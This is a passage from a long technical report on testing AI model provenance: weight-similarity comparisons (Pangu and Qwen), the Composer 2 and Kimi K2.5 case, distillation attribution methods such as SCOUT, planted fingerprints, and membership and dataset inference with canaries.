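Most other pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the accusation the next day, saying its model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025).

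The measure reduces millions of weights to one number per table, so each comparison rests on a few dozen numbers. Those numbers are not independent, because neighbouring layers tend to have similar spreads. Two smooth curves can correlate strongly because both rise towards the end, and similar design choices or training settings might produce that shape without copying. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9, and Yoon and colleagues did not show how high unrelated models with similar designs could score.

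In a later, larger test on LeaFBench, the measure detected 99.2% of related models at a false-alarm rate of 1%, according to Zhang and Goldstein. That would give a likelihood ratio of about 99 for Pangu if its score is above the benchmark's threshold and the benchmark's unrelated models are as similar in design as Pangu and Qwen. Yoon and colleagues showed that the curves persisted in a known case of upcycling, when Alibaba turned a small Qwen model into a mixture of experts. This makes a missed copy less likely but provides no information about false alarms.

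HonestAGI then reported more similarities, including in the layers' bias terms and internal activity. sweetsky123's *LLM-Fingerprint*, a re-upload of the group's deleted page, concedes that "One or two types of overlap can be coincidences" but argues that Pangu has too many. That argument is weaker if the overlaps aren't independent, and one shared design choice could produce several of them at once, so the examiner can't simply multiply their ratios. The page also mentions messages from supposed Huawei insiders, whose identities the group could not confirm.

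Critics also pointed to a copyright notice naming the Qwen team, which zhangxinyue (2025) reports was in Huawei's published code. Huawei acknowledged using open-source code, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Qwen's code, but a company can run borrowed code on weights it trained from scratch.

Both models' weights are public, so an examiner can go beyond the correlation of 0.927 and apply Zhu and colleagues' test for altered architectures to the individual layers and experts. The examiner can also check the method on the Qwen model known to be upcycled and on unrelated mixture-of-experts models. If Huawei copied the layers, hidden units in the two models should pair up far more consistently than they would by chance. Similar training settings alone would not cause that consistency.

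### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor did not publish Composer 2's weights, so outsiders could not test them. The first strong evidence of the model's origin was the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". KOCPC, a technology site, reports that a developer saw it on March 19, 2026, while experimenting with Cursor's connection settings, and posted it online. The obvious reading was Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning, and "0317" looked like March 17, two days earlier.

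The identifier was much better evidence than a model's claim to be Kimi, because engineers choose identifiers to track what they are running, and Cursor had little reason to put a rival's name on an unrelated model. The main alternative was that the identifier belonged to a different model, perhaps an experiment running on the same system. KOCPC also reports that Moonshot's side pointed to an identical tokenizer, which was weaker evidence because a developer can reuse a tokenizer without reusing any weights.

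Within days, Moonshot and Cursor both confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. Willison (2026) reproduces Moonshot's statement of March 20. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor later based Composer 2.5 on the same model.

The label correctly indicated descent, but some people mistakenly took it as proof of wrongdoing. KOCPC reports that Moonshot's side asked why Cursor had not paid, but Moonshot said in a statement that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks under "an authorized commercial partnership".

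### Why these tests miss distillation

A student model that starts from its own random weights does not take on its teacher's arrangement of units, however many of the teacher's answers it learns from. Zhu and colleagues count such a pair as independent. If the student starts from a third model's weights, the tests identify that model, so they would trace DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B only to Alibaba's Qwen.

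Zhang and colleagues seem to report an exception. FuseLLM started from Llama 2's weights, and its developers trained it on the output probabilities of two other models, OpenLLaMA and MPT. REEF scored its similarity to those two at 0.67 and 0.62, which Zhang and colleagues count as successful identifications. But in Tang and colleagues' test, unrelated models averaged 0.73, so these scores are not evidence of a connection. A similar model, FuseChat, has much higher scores of 0.9278, 0.9701 and 0.9991, but they are identical to the scores for three pruned Llama models in the same table, which suggests a copying error.

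The training-order test might in principle detect distillation, since a model's text contains a faint signal of its training order. But Kuditipudi and colleagues did not test distilled models, and the signal was already hard to find in the ancestor's own text. A planted word pattern could also pass from teacher to student, so finding it would not prove that anyone had copied the weights.

Comparing Kimi K3's weights with Claude's would therefore not settle the dispute, even if Anthropic allowed it. A match would point to theft of the model itself, which is a different accusation from the one Kratsios made. Moonshot could still have trained K3 on millions of Claude's answers even if the weights did not match.

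## Testing whether a model was trained on another model's outputs

A student model doesn't inherit its teacher's weights, so an examiner has to look for signs of distillation in what the student writes or in the probabilities it assigns to text. Both approaches rely on differences in how models write.

### Telling which model wrote a text

Stylometric attribution means inferring from wording, syntax and formatting which model wrote a text, or which model's outputs its writer was trained on. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell apart answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the right model for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers themselves did much worse, choosing correctly between two models only 60% to 70% of the time, according to Carnegie Mellon University's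 *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*. A reader's impression that a text "sounds like Claude" is therefore weak evidence, even if the reader is an expert.

The classifier's label can be strong evidence of which model wrote a text. If its errors are spread evenly over the other four models, the label "Claude" is about 130 times as probable for a text by Claude as for a text by any one of the others (97.1% ÷ 0.7%). This could help an examiner who suspects that a service is secretly passing requests to Claude.

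Sun and colleagues traced most of the differences to word choice, but the patterns persisted when another model rewrote, translated or summarised the texts. Paraphrasing a teacher's answers before training on them may therefore not remove every trace of the teacher. The label can also point to the model that wrote the first draft, even if another model rewrote it.

Asking a language model who wrote a text works much less well. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) showed nine models one another's answers and asked which of five model families had written each one, with the option to say they could not tell. The models were right 33.8% of the time when the model that wrote the answer was released before their own training cutoff, and 14.9% of the time when it was released later.

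Choi and colleagues conclude that models reliably recognise their own family, but the scores suggest that the models may mostly have a habit of naming it. GPT models scored 0.37 for recognising GPT's mathematics answers on the F1 measure, which penalises both missed texts and false claims and has a maximum of 1. Two of the nine authors were GPT models, so a model that answered "GPT" every time would have scored about 0.36, assuming that each author supplied the same number of texts. If Claude says that it wrote a passage by Kimi K3, that is therefore hardly evidence that Kimi K3 was trained on Claude's outputs.

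### From resemblance to training

Suppose a classifier labels K3's answers as Claude's. If K3 was running on the examiner's own machine, the label is wrong about which model wrote them. It could still be a sign that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's text, but two models can write alike for other reasons. Both may have learned from the same web pages or from the same third model. Their developers may also have rewarded similar answers, since people who rate chatbots tend to like the same things.

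Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which model wrote an answer, leaving one model out of the training data. When they gave the classifier that model's answers, it tended to label them as ChatGPT's. This result doesn't show whether the other models' developers trained on ChatGPT's outputs, deliberately or through web text, or whether ChatGPT's style is simply the most typical.

Overall similarity can also point to the wrong teacher when a model was distilled from another. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained small GPT-2 models on the outputs of five larger ones. On one set of science questions, a student of the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 scored 0.65 for similarity to its teacher and 0.71 for similarity to the 70-billion-weight version. Across their tests, similarity scores distinguished the true teacher from the others barely better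 than chance. The probability each teacher assigned to the student's text was no more reliable. Gemma, for example, assigned much lower probability to its own student's summaries than to those of other students.

A student model's style also doesn't have to match the name it gives itself, as the August 2026 imitation experiment showed. So when one model resembles another, a false identity claim can't prove that the first was trained on the second's outputs.

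### Teacher attribution from sentence structure

Wadhwa and colleagues got better results by using sentence structure instead of words. They replaced each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and found the 50 most common sequences of four parts of speech across the teachers' outputs. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise each teacher from these sequences and applied it to the students' outputs.

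This method needs only text from the student and the candidate teachers. It was right for 51% to 71% of outputs, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. On news summaries it scored 60%, and on general instructions 55%, slightly below a classifier that used the words themselves. Wadhwa and colleagues say the practical implications of these accuracies are unclear.

GPT-2 is a very weak model from 2019 that had never been trained as an assistant, so unlike most modern students, it had no established style of its own to compete with the teacher's. The classifier also has no "none of these" option, so it would assign even a model that wasn't distilled from any teacher to one of the five.

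### When the true teacher is not on the list

An accuracy figure for a classifier applies only if the true teacher is one of its candidates. Suppose a classifier chooses between five teachers, A to E, and is right about 90% of answers written by their students. Its errors are spread evenly over the other four teachers. An examiner applies it to a student of a sixth model, F, which writes rather like A. These figures are invented:

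| True teacher | Probability that the classifier names A |
|---|---|
| A | 90% |
| B, C, D or E | 2.5% |
| F, which is not on the list | 70% |

The classifier's accuracy on students of F is zero, because F is not one of its labels. The label A is good evidence that the teacher was A rather than B, with a likelihood ratio of 36 (90 ÷ 2.5), but almost no evidence that it was A rather than F, with a ratio of about 1.3 (90 ÷ 70).

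Suppose a classifier can choose only among five teacher models, A to E, and is given one answer from each of 1,000 student models. Each of the five taught 100 students, and a sixth model, F, taught the other 500. The classifier names A as the teacher for 90 of A's students, 10 of the students taught by B to E, and 350 of F's. Only 90 of those 450 verdicts are right, or 20%. Without F's students, 90 of 100 would be right. An examiner who reports "90% accurate" is assuming that no student could have had a teacher outside the list.

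The classifier usually divides 100% among the five candidates, so a high score does not rule out a source outside the list. A score of 99% for A means that A fits far better than B, C, D or E, but a sixth model, F, could fit better than A.

Collecting more text makes the error look more certain. If the examiner classifies 200 answers by one student of F, about 140 will be labeled A, and a majority vote will name A almost every time. The count is more useful than the majority, because a student of A should produce about 180 such labels, so 140 is suspiciously low. But the examiner can only learn the expected count by testing known students of A, since a student's answers resemble A's less closely than A's own answers do.

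In a real dispute, the list of candidate source models is almost never complete. The developer may have used an unreleased model, a small open one that nobody listed, or a mixture of several. The examiner therefore needs a test that can return an inconclusive result.

### SCOUT

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, published such a test in September 2026. Their method, SCOUT, also uses sentence structure and needs only text. It works as follows:

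1. Put the same prompts to the suspected student and every candidate teacher. Jang and colleagues used sets of 200, and kept the first 2,000 characters of each answer.
2. Replace each word with its part of speech and count every sequence of three, four or five.
3. Average the counts for each candidate to make a profile of its style. Ignore the 15% of sequences whose frequency varies least between candidates.
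4. Measure how far the student's answers are from each profile.
5. Correct each distance for how close the other candidates are to the same profile:

   score = (student's average distance − other candidates' average distance) ÷ spread of the other candidates' distances

6. Pick the candidate with the lowest score if it beats the runner-up by more than a set threshold. Otherwise, abstain.

Step 5 corrects for teachers whose style is typical of models in general. Suppose a student is 0.30 from A's profile and 0.32 from B's, so A looks slightly closer. The other candidates are on average 0.31 from A and 0.42 from B, and both spreads are 0.05. The student's score is therefore −0.2 for A and −2.0 for B. SCOUT picks B because the student is unusually close to B, but only about as close to A as the other candidates are on average.

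Some of the sequences are easy to recognise. Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B often writes phrases like "let me start", Llama 3.3 uses headings like "Step 1", and OpenAI's gpt-oss leaves out subjects and articles, as in "Thus answer:". Students show these habits even when the examiner's prompts differ from the training prompts.

To measure SCOUT's error rates, Jang and colleagues tested it on 19 small student models trained on mathematics and 19 trained on conversation. Each student had learned from gpt-oss, Llama or Qwen, and the list of candidate teachers also included Google's Gemma as a decoy. SCOUT had to name the right teacher on two separate sets of prompts. It did so for 18 of the mathematics students and 15 of the conversation students. When Jang and colleagues removed the true teacher from the list, SCOUT abstained for every student.

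The trial found no false detections among 19 students, but the true rate could be as high as about 15% (at 95% confidence). The likelihood ratio on mathematics could then be as low as 6 (a 95% detection rate ÷ a 15% false detection rate), or lower if students of the same teacher tend to give the same result. The trial also measured false detections only on students of an unlisted teacher. The rate could differ for a commercial model that was not distilled from another model but learned from web pages full of Claude's answers.

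SCOUT also did well on models that other developers had trained further after distillation. It was tested on twelve public models descended from two that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model, R1. Most of the twelve had since gone through reinforcement learning without any more of R1's answers. SCOUT picked R1 from ten candidates for all twelve, on all four sets of prompts, and did not pick it for the two base models DeepSeek had started from. With five prompts, it got more than ten of the twelve right on average.

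This is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily erase a teacher's style, although the twelve models share two parents and so are far from independent. The result also depends on the percentage of sequences SCOUT ignores in step 3. With conversation prompts from the OASST1 dataset, SCOUT identified R1 for all twelve models when it ignored 10% or 15% of the sequences, but for only one when it ignored none or 25%. An examiner should choose the percentage in advance and check that other percentages give the same verdict.

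### What SCOUT's verdicts mean

Adding models similar to the true teacher to the list of candidates can change the result. Jang and colleagues tested seven models trained on R1's answers. With the original ten candidates, SCOUT picked R1 for all seven. When they added the other six students of R1 to the list, it picked R1 for only one. If the test picks another student of R1, the family of styles is right, but a court that relied on the result could blame the wrong company. The safest conclusion from such a test is that the model learned from R1 or from a very similar model.

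Leaving related models off the list would hide this uncertainty without removing it. An examiner testing K3 against Claude should include other models that may have learned from Claude, such as the Qwen models that Anthropic accuses Alibaba of training on Claude's reasoning. If SCOUT then can't distinguish between Claude and Qwen as the source, the examiner should report that.

A student can also have several teachers. Dream-7B, an open model, learned from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its style moved towards both. If two teachers on the list contributed about equally, their scores may be so close that SCOUT abstains, even though either would be a correct answer. The examiner should therefore report every candidate's score as well as the verdict.

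SCOUT may abstain even if the developer used one of the candidates, because abstaining means only that the student's current answers don't single one out. Jang and colleagues showed this by training students on one teacher and then on 800 answers from another. A quarter of the way through the second round of training, SCOUT identified the new teacher in all 36 cases. In a similar experiment, they took the new teacher off the candidate list at the end, and SCOUT identified the original one in 6 of 18 cases, no better than chance.

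A distiller could exploit this to disguise the first teacher, by finishing with a short round of training on another model's outputs. When the second teacher was weaker than the first, the students' median accuracy on two mathematics tests fell by 10.5 and 13.6 percentage points. When it was at least as strong, accuracy rose, so a distiller with access to two good teachers might be able to do this without losing accuracy.

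### Comparing a student with its earlier self

An examiner with access to more than the student's text can measure how the student has changed. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (July 2026), Rawat, Chen and colleagues measure how much more probable a candidate teacher's answers are under the student than under an earlier checkpoint, which is a saved version of the same model or an older relative. They use the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives each token. A lower loss means that the text is more predictable to the model.

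shift towards a teacher = earlier checkpoint's loss on the teacher's answers − student's loss on them

Suppose the earlier checkpoint has a loss of 1.00 on A's answers and the student has a loss of 0.80. On B's answers the losses are 0.55 and 0.50. The loss fell by 0.20 on A's answers and only 0.05 on B's, which suggests that A was the teacher. The student's loss is lower on B's answers than on A's, but so was the earlier checkpoint's, probably because B's text is simpler.

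The examiner needs token probabilities from the student and the earlier checkpoint, and a few hundred answers from each candidate teacher. With these, Rawat and colleagues identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 of their small mathematics students. They also identified R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven public models distilled from it. Without the earlier checkpoint, they could not identify the teacher of any student of Qwen or gpt-oss. In one trial, 32 training examples were enough for the right teacher to rank first.

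Those results assume that the true teacher is on the list. Deciding whether any listed model was the teacher is much harder. To do this, Rawat and colleagues require the top candidate to beat the runner-up by a threshold on two sets of prompts. They detected 13 of the 19 students, including all 12 whose teacher was a reasoning model but only one of the seven trained on Llama's outputs.

When the threshold was set using other students of the same teacher, the method made no false detections among 19 students whose teacher had been removed from the list. When it was set without any of that teacher's students, the method made five, and the likelihood ratio was only about 2.6 (68% ÷ 26%). An examiner who suspects that Claude was the teacher should therefore first train some students on Claude's answers and use them to set the threshold.

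Jang and colleagues reran the method on the same mathematics students and on their own conversation students, and got somewhat worse results. Each group had 19 students. For each test, the table shows how many students were matched to their true teacher when it was listed, and how many were wrongly matched to another model when it was removed. The table gives two figures for these false detections, one for a threshold set with other students of the same teacher and one for a threshold set without them.

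| Test | Mathematics: detected | Mathematics: false detections | Conversation: detected | Conversation: false detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wadhwa and colleagues' classifier, with a threshold added | 14 | 11 / 11 | 11 | 0 / 0 |
| Rawat and colleagues' earlier-checkpoint test | 11 | 3 / 10 | 13 | 5 / 12 |
| SCOUT | 18 | 0 / 0 | 15 | 0 / 0 |

Jang and colleagues were comparing their own method with rivals, so an independent replication would be valuable. The earlier-checkpoint test had one clear advantage in their trials. When they added R1's other students to the list, the test still picked R1 for six of the seven models, while SCOUT picked R1 for one.

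That advantage disappears if the earlier checkpoint has already learned from the teacher. For the twelve descendants of R1's students, using the distilled parent as the checkpoint reduced the number of correct answers on mathematics from twelve to three. This could easily happen with Kimi, because the obvious checkpoint for K3 is K2.5, which called itself Claude even more often than K3 did. If Moonshot trained both on Claude's outputs, the shift between them might be small.

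The test also needs the teacher's full reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, they did not identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven models. Outsiders usually can't see the full reasoning of closed models such as Claude, so the suspected teacher's owner may be the only one who can run the test properly. The test can also fail when the teacher was given unusual instructions. When the training answers came from Llama with a specialised prompt that changed its style, the test identified Llama as the teacher of only two of four students. Showing the candidates a few of the student's answers beforehand raised this to three.

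### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss

Rawat and colleagues also applied their test to three well-known models whose teachers, if any, are unknown. They describe the results as preliminary. One author works for OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, although the third model tested is OpenAI's own.

The clearest result is for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team released a preview in November 2024, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the final QwQ-32B followed in March. On both sets of prompts, the final version had shifted from the preview towards R1 far more than towards any other candidate. The preview checkpoint is close to the final model and R1 came out between the two, so the Qwen team may well have trained the final version on R1's outputs. But training on the outputs of a similar model that wasn't among the candidates could produce the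 same shift.

For R1, the test ranked OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview near the top. The checkpoint was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, an older and much smaller model, so the shift includes the effects of everything DeepSeek changed between the two. Any training that taught R1 to reason at length would probably make other reasoning models' text more predictable to it.

A second test checks whether a model has learned o1 and o3's unusually frequent use of characters outside the basic English set. The examiner gives the model o1's text twice, once as written and once with those characters replaced by codes, and measures how much the replacement raises the loss relative to the checkpoint. The increase was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four students trained on o1's answers, and at most 0.037 for nine models that Rawat and colleagues did not expect to have learned from o1. For R1 it was 0.937, about 13 times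 the highest value for a known student of o1. An increase that large is hard to interpret, and much of it may come from how badly the old checkpoint handles such characters.

The result for gpt-oss is weaker still. OpenAI has released no suitable earlier checkpoint, so Rawat and colleagues mainly used GPT-2 XL, which is several generations older. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest among the candidate teachers. This doesn't establish that OpenAI distilled these Chinese models, because it could have trained gpt-oss on o1's reasoning, which R1 and QwQ might resemble for other reasons. The candidates included o1, but only the text that OpenAI shows to users, because OpenAI hides the original reasoning. The most plausible teacher was therefore effectively missing, and R1 and QwQ may have ranked highest because they were the most similar to it.

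### Marks that the owner plants in advance

All of these tests rely on traits that the teacher model happens to have, which other models may share. An owner can avoid this problem by adding a secret pattern to its model's outputs and later checking whether a suspect model has learned it. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, February 2026) presents a version designed to survive distillation.

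It builds on an older watermark. Before the teacher writes each token, a program combines a secret key with the previous two tokens to divide the vocabulary at random into two equal halves, called green and red. The older watermark makes every green token slightly more likely. Over a long text, the teacher uses more green tokens than expected by chance, and a student trained on the text learns a weaker version of the same bias.

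Raising the probability of every green token wastes effort on words that no student would use in that position. Xu and colleagues therefore run a small stand-in for the unknown student, and adjust each token by

adjustment = *q* × (1 − *L*) if the token is green, or −*q* × *L* if it is red

where *q* is the probability that the stand-in gives the token, and *L* is the total probability that it gives to green tokens. If *L* is 0.4, a green token with a probability of 0.3 gets an adjustment of +0.18, and one with a probability of 0.001 gets only +0.0006. A red token with a probability of 0.3 gets −0.12. The program multiplies these values by a chosen strength before the teacher picks a token. Most of the change therefore goes to tokens that a student is likely to learn.

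As with other planted fingerprints, the owner should deposit the secret key with a third party before any dispute. To test a suspect, the owner gives it many short contexts and measures how often its next token is green. If the suspect has no connection to the key, the expected share is 50%. For *n* contexts and an observed share of *g*,

p = exp(−2*n*(*g* − 0.5)²)

With 10,000 contexts and a green share of 52%, p is exp(−8), or about 0.0003. With a share of 51%, p is about 0.14, which is almost no evidence. The formula is conservative, so the real false-alarm rate should be lower than p.

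This p-value is easier to defend than one based on natural resemblance. The null hypothesis is that the suspect's outputs don't depend on the key. Because the owner chose the key at random, the expected share under this hypothesis is 50%, however similar the two models' styles are. The owner therefore doesn't have to find unrelated models to use as controls, or worry that the list of possible teachers is incomplete. By contrast, when SCOUT finds that a student is unusually close to Claude, the result is meaningful only relative to the other models tested.

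Xu and colleagues tested the mark on students that had learned grade-school mathematics from a marked teacher. In the hardest setting, the examiner saw only text, and the student had a different architecture from the stand-in. The test detected 55% of 100 marked students, compared with 24% for the older watermark, and flagged none of 100 unmarked ones. Because it missed the other 45%, failing to find the mark is weak evidence that a student wasn't trained on the teacher's outputs.

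The mark also makes the teacher worse. At the strength used in that trial, the teacher solved 67% of the problems, compared with about 80% at a weaker strength. Few companies would accept that loss for all their customers, so Xu and colleagues suggest marking only answers sent to suspicious accounts. The owner would then have to recognise those accounts while they are active, which is hard if each one sends only a few requests a day, as Anthropic says Moonshot's did.

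The evidence is also weaker if only some of the student's training answers carried the mark. If a quarter of them did, and the excess of green tokens fell in proportion, a share of 52% would become 50.5%. The owner would then need 16 times as many contexts, or 160,000, to get the same p-value.

A very small p-value shows that marked text influenced the suspect model, but not whether the developer collected that text directly or got it second-hand. An owner could narrow this down by using a different key for each group of suspicious accounts. If K3 produced the green tokens of only one key more often than chance, Anthropic would know which group of accounts the text first came from, though it would still need its account records to connect that group to Moonshot.

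## Testing whether particular texts were in the training data

Anthropic can mark Claude's answers before anyone trains on them, but most authors and publishers had no chance to mark their work before developers collected it from the web. To find out whether a model learned from their work, they have to look for traces of it in the probabilities the model assigns to the text or in what the model can reproduce.

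### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues tried it on models trained on data such as hospital discharge records, where the fact that someone's record is included can itself be sensitive. Training raises the probability a model assigns to the texts it is trained on, so the simplest version measures the model's loss on a text and treats a low loss as a sign that the text was in the training data.

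A low loss can also mean that the text is easy to predict. A model may have a lower loss on a standard software licence it never trained on than on an odd poem it did train on. To correct for this, researchers can compare the loss with how far an ordinary compression program shrinks the text, look only at the words to which the model gave the lowest probability (a test called Min-K%), or subtract the loss of a reference model that was not trained on the text.

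Papers usually report a test's performance as its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text that was not in the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### Tests that detect the date

Min-K% had an AUC of about 0.7 on WikiMIA, a benchmark that treats Wikipedia articles from before 2023 as training texts and articles from after 2023 as the comparison. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with Wikipedia texts that the model's developers had set aside from the same collection as the training data, and the AUC fell to about 0.5.

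They then replaced WikiMIA's older articles with these set-aside texts. The model had trained on neither group, yet the AUC was again about 0.7. The test had been detecting the articles' age, which shows in the events they cover and in slight differences of style. Banaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple classifiers beat the best reported tests on several published benchmarks without using the model at all.

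Their own experiment, the OLMo 2 study, avoided this problem. They matched documents into 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, and tossed a coin to decide which document of each pair went into the training data. They then re-ran a 50-billion-token stage of a small OLMo 2 model's training with the chosen documents inserted. Ai2's released model served as a control, because it had trained on the same data in the same order apart from the inserted documents.

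For documents that the model saw once, plain loss had an AUC of 0.519, and the best test without a reference model reached 0.566. Using the twin as the reference raised the AUC to 0.767. But with the threshold set to flag 1% of the documents left out, even this test flagged only 3.8% of those inserted, a likelihood ratio of 3.8. If one in 500 of the documents tested had been in the training data, fewer than one in 100 of those flagged would have been in it.

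Some texts are easier to detect than others. The test detected 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange when its threshold was set on similar posts. It detected 79% of scientific papers that the model had seen eight times, although that figure comes from only about 100 pairs. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), another benchmark built to make the comparison fair, reports a best AUC of 0.68 and finds curated mathematics much easier to detect than other data.

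### Dataset inference

A test that does slightly better than chance on one text can become useful when an examiner combines hundreds. Maini and colleagues developed dataset inference for this purpose. It works as follows:

1. The owner supplies a suspect set, such as published chapters, and a held-out set from the same source that the developer can't have seen, such as unpublished drafts.
2. The examiner divides each set into two parts, A and B.
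3. For every text in the A parts, the examiner calculates many membership scores from the suspect model's token probabilities. Maini and colleagues used 52.
4. A linear regression learns how to weight the scores, with suspect texts labelled 0 and held-out texts labelled 1. The best weights differ from one kind of text to another.
5. The examiner applies these weights to the B parts, which gives each text a single number. A significance test then asks whether the suspect texts average lower than the held-out ones by more than chance would explain.

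Suppose the suspect texts average 0.47 and the held-out texts 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each set. The one-sided p-value is about 0.12 with 100 texts in each set and about 0.0001 with 1,000, although the difference between the averages is the same.

Maini and colleagues tested Pythia models on 20 parts of the Pile, using 1,000 training texts and 1,000 set-aside texts from each. With the largest model, every p-value was below their threshold of 0.1, and many were far below it. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough. When they compared two groups of set-aside texts, every p-value was above 0.1, so the test produced no false positives.

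Twenty correct results are still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. These checks also used only 500 texts per group, which made them less likely to detect a small difference between the groups.

The method needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version that needs only the model's output. The examiner fine-tunes the model on part of the suspect collection and measures how much its output changes on the rest. The change is larger if the model had already been trained on the collection.

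### When the held-out texts do not match

A large sample makes even a small difference between the two sets statistically significant, whether or not training caused it. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*. They shuffled 1,400 posts by one blogger and fine-tuned a small model on 450 of them. They then ran dataset inference on two groups of the remaining posts, which the model had not seen. The test wrongly indicated training in all five versions of the trial, with p-values of 0.002 or less.

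A classifier that read only the text could barely tell the two groups apart, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.59. The difference between the groups tended to grow as the researchers took more passages from each post, probably because passages from one post share its subject and vocabulary. Shuffling posts therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison if the examiner then cuts them into passages and counts each one as independent. A dishonest author could also choose unusual drafts for the held-out set to make the published work look like training data.

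Public test sets have a similar problem. Benchmarks often come with separate training and test questions, and the test questions seem an obvious held-out set for the training questions. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) used them this way on three sizes of OLMo 2, whose developers had trained it on the training questions of GSM8K but not on those of MMLU or DROP. Dataset inference indicated training on all three benchmarks at every size. A positive result was therefore equally likely whether or not the model had been trained on a benchmark's training questions, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.

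An examiner who compares a model with an earlier version can also be misled by the model's wider training. In the OLMo 2 experiment, most of the inserted text came from scientific papers. Papers that Banaei and colleagues had left out still became more predictable, with their loss falling by 0.042. Loss on the included papers fell by only 0.023 more. Without comparable papers that the model had not seen, an examiner could mistake training on the subject for training on a particular paper.

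### Making valid comparison texts

Zhao and colleagues proposed generating the held-out set artificially. They cut the suspect texts into short passages, fine-tune a language model on some of them, and use it to write new endings for the others. They then train two classifiers to distinguish the real endings from the synthetic ones, one using only the text and the other also using the suspect model's membership scores. If the second classifier is more accurate, the suspect model's scores differ between real and synthetic endings in a way that the text alone doesn't explain.

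A threshold of 0.05 gave the right answer for the blog posts and for all 16 parts of the Pile tested. For four of the 16, the p-value for texts outside the training data was between 0.06 and 0.09, so the original method's threshold of 0.1 would have wrongly identified those texts as training data.

Zarzecki and colleagues repeated the test with only 2,000 texts per collection, about the size of a typical benchmark. They also tried CoDeC, which doesn't require a held-out set. It checks whether a model predicts a text better when given another text from the same collection first. The improvement should be smaller if the model was trained on that collection. The table combines results for four parts of the Pile and four sizes of Pythia.

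| Method | Training collections detected, of 16 | Other collections wrongly flagged, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference with real held-out texts | 12 | 0 |
| Synthetic texts, generator trained on 2,000 texts | 0 | 4 |
| Synthetic texts, generator trained on nearly the whole collection | 7 | 0 |
| CoDeC | 16 | 16 |

The small generator produced endings that a classifier could easily recognise as synthetic, and this difference hid any sign of training. Synthetic texts may therefore work better for a newspaper archive than for a single author with a few hundred pages. CoDeC flagged everything, so it appears to detect a model's familiarity with a kind of text and can't show which texts of that kind a developer used.

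A better reference model also reduces the number of matched pairs needed. Thirteen pairs can be enough, but only with the twin. Banaei and colleagues needed 87 pairs with the public checkpoint from before training on the inserted documents, but only 14 with a model trained on the same data in a different order. A developer could train such a reference model voluntarily or under a court order. Outsiders can do so only for the few models whose data and training methods are public.

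### The unknown false-positive rate

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that membership inference can't prove a text was in the training data, even with better comparison texts. To accuse a developer fairly, an examiner needs the false-positive rate, which is the probability that the test would flag the text if the developer had left it out. Measuring it directly would require retraining the model without the text, preferably many times. Outsiders have only one version of the model and don't know what else was in its training data.

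A test's false alarm rate on other texts can differ from its rate on the text in question. Suppose that half of all training runs that exclude a certain poem would still produce a model that predicts it well, while every run would produce a model that predicts the comparison texts poorly. A test that flags well-predicted texts would raise no false alarms on 1,000 comparison texts, even though its false alarm rate for the poem is 50%.

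Comparison texts drawn from the same source can also fail, because other web pages repeat details from a text once it is published. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A test that used a Leo Osborne version of the novel as its held-out text would still flag the published book, even if the model had not trained on it. A model whose developer had removed every passage of the novels from the training data would assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan sites use the name.

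This objection is strongest for famous works and much weaker for a technical manual that nobody quotes. A test with an uncertain false-positive rate can still add some weight to other evidence, but the examiner can't present its p-value as the chance of a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem: randomly chosen strings planted in the text, secret watermarks, and long passages that the model reproduces word for word.

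### Canaries

A canary is a random string that an owner plants in a text before publishing it. Suppose a publisher generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and hides it in the code of a web page, where people won't read it but a program collecting text will. The publisher keeps the other 999 secret. Later, an examiner measures the suspect model's loss on each of the 1,000 strings, which is lower the better the model predicts the string, and ranks them from lowest to highest loss.

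If the model never saw the planted string, that string is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, so

p = rank of the planted string ÷ number of possible strings

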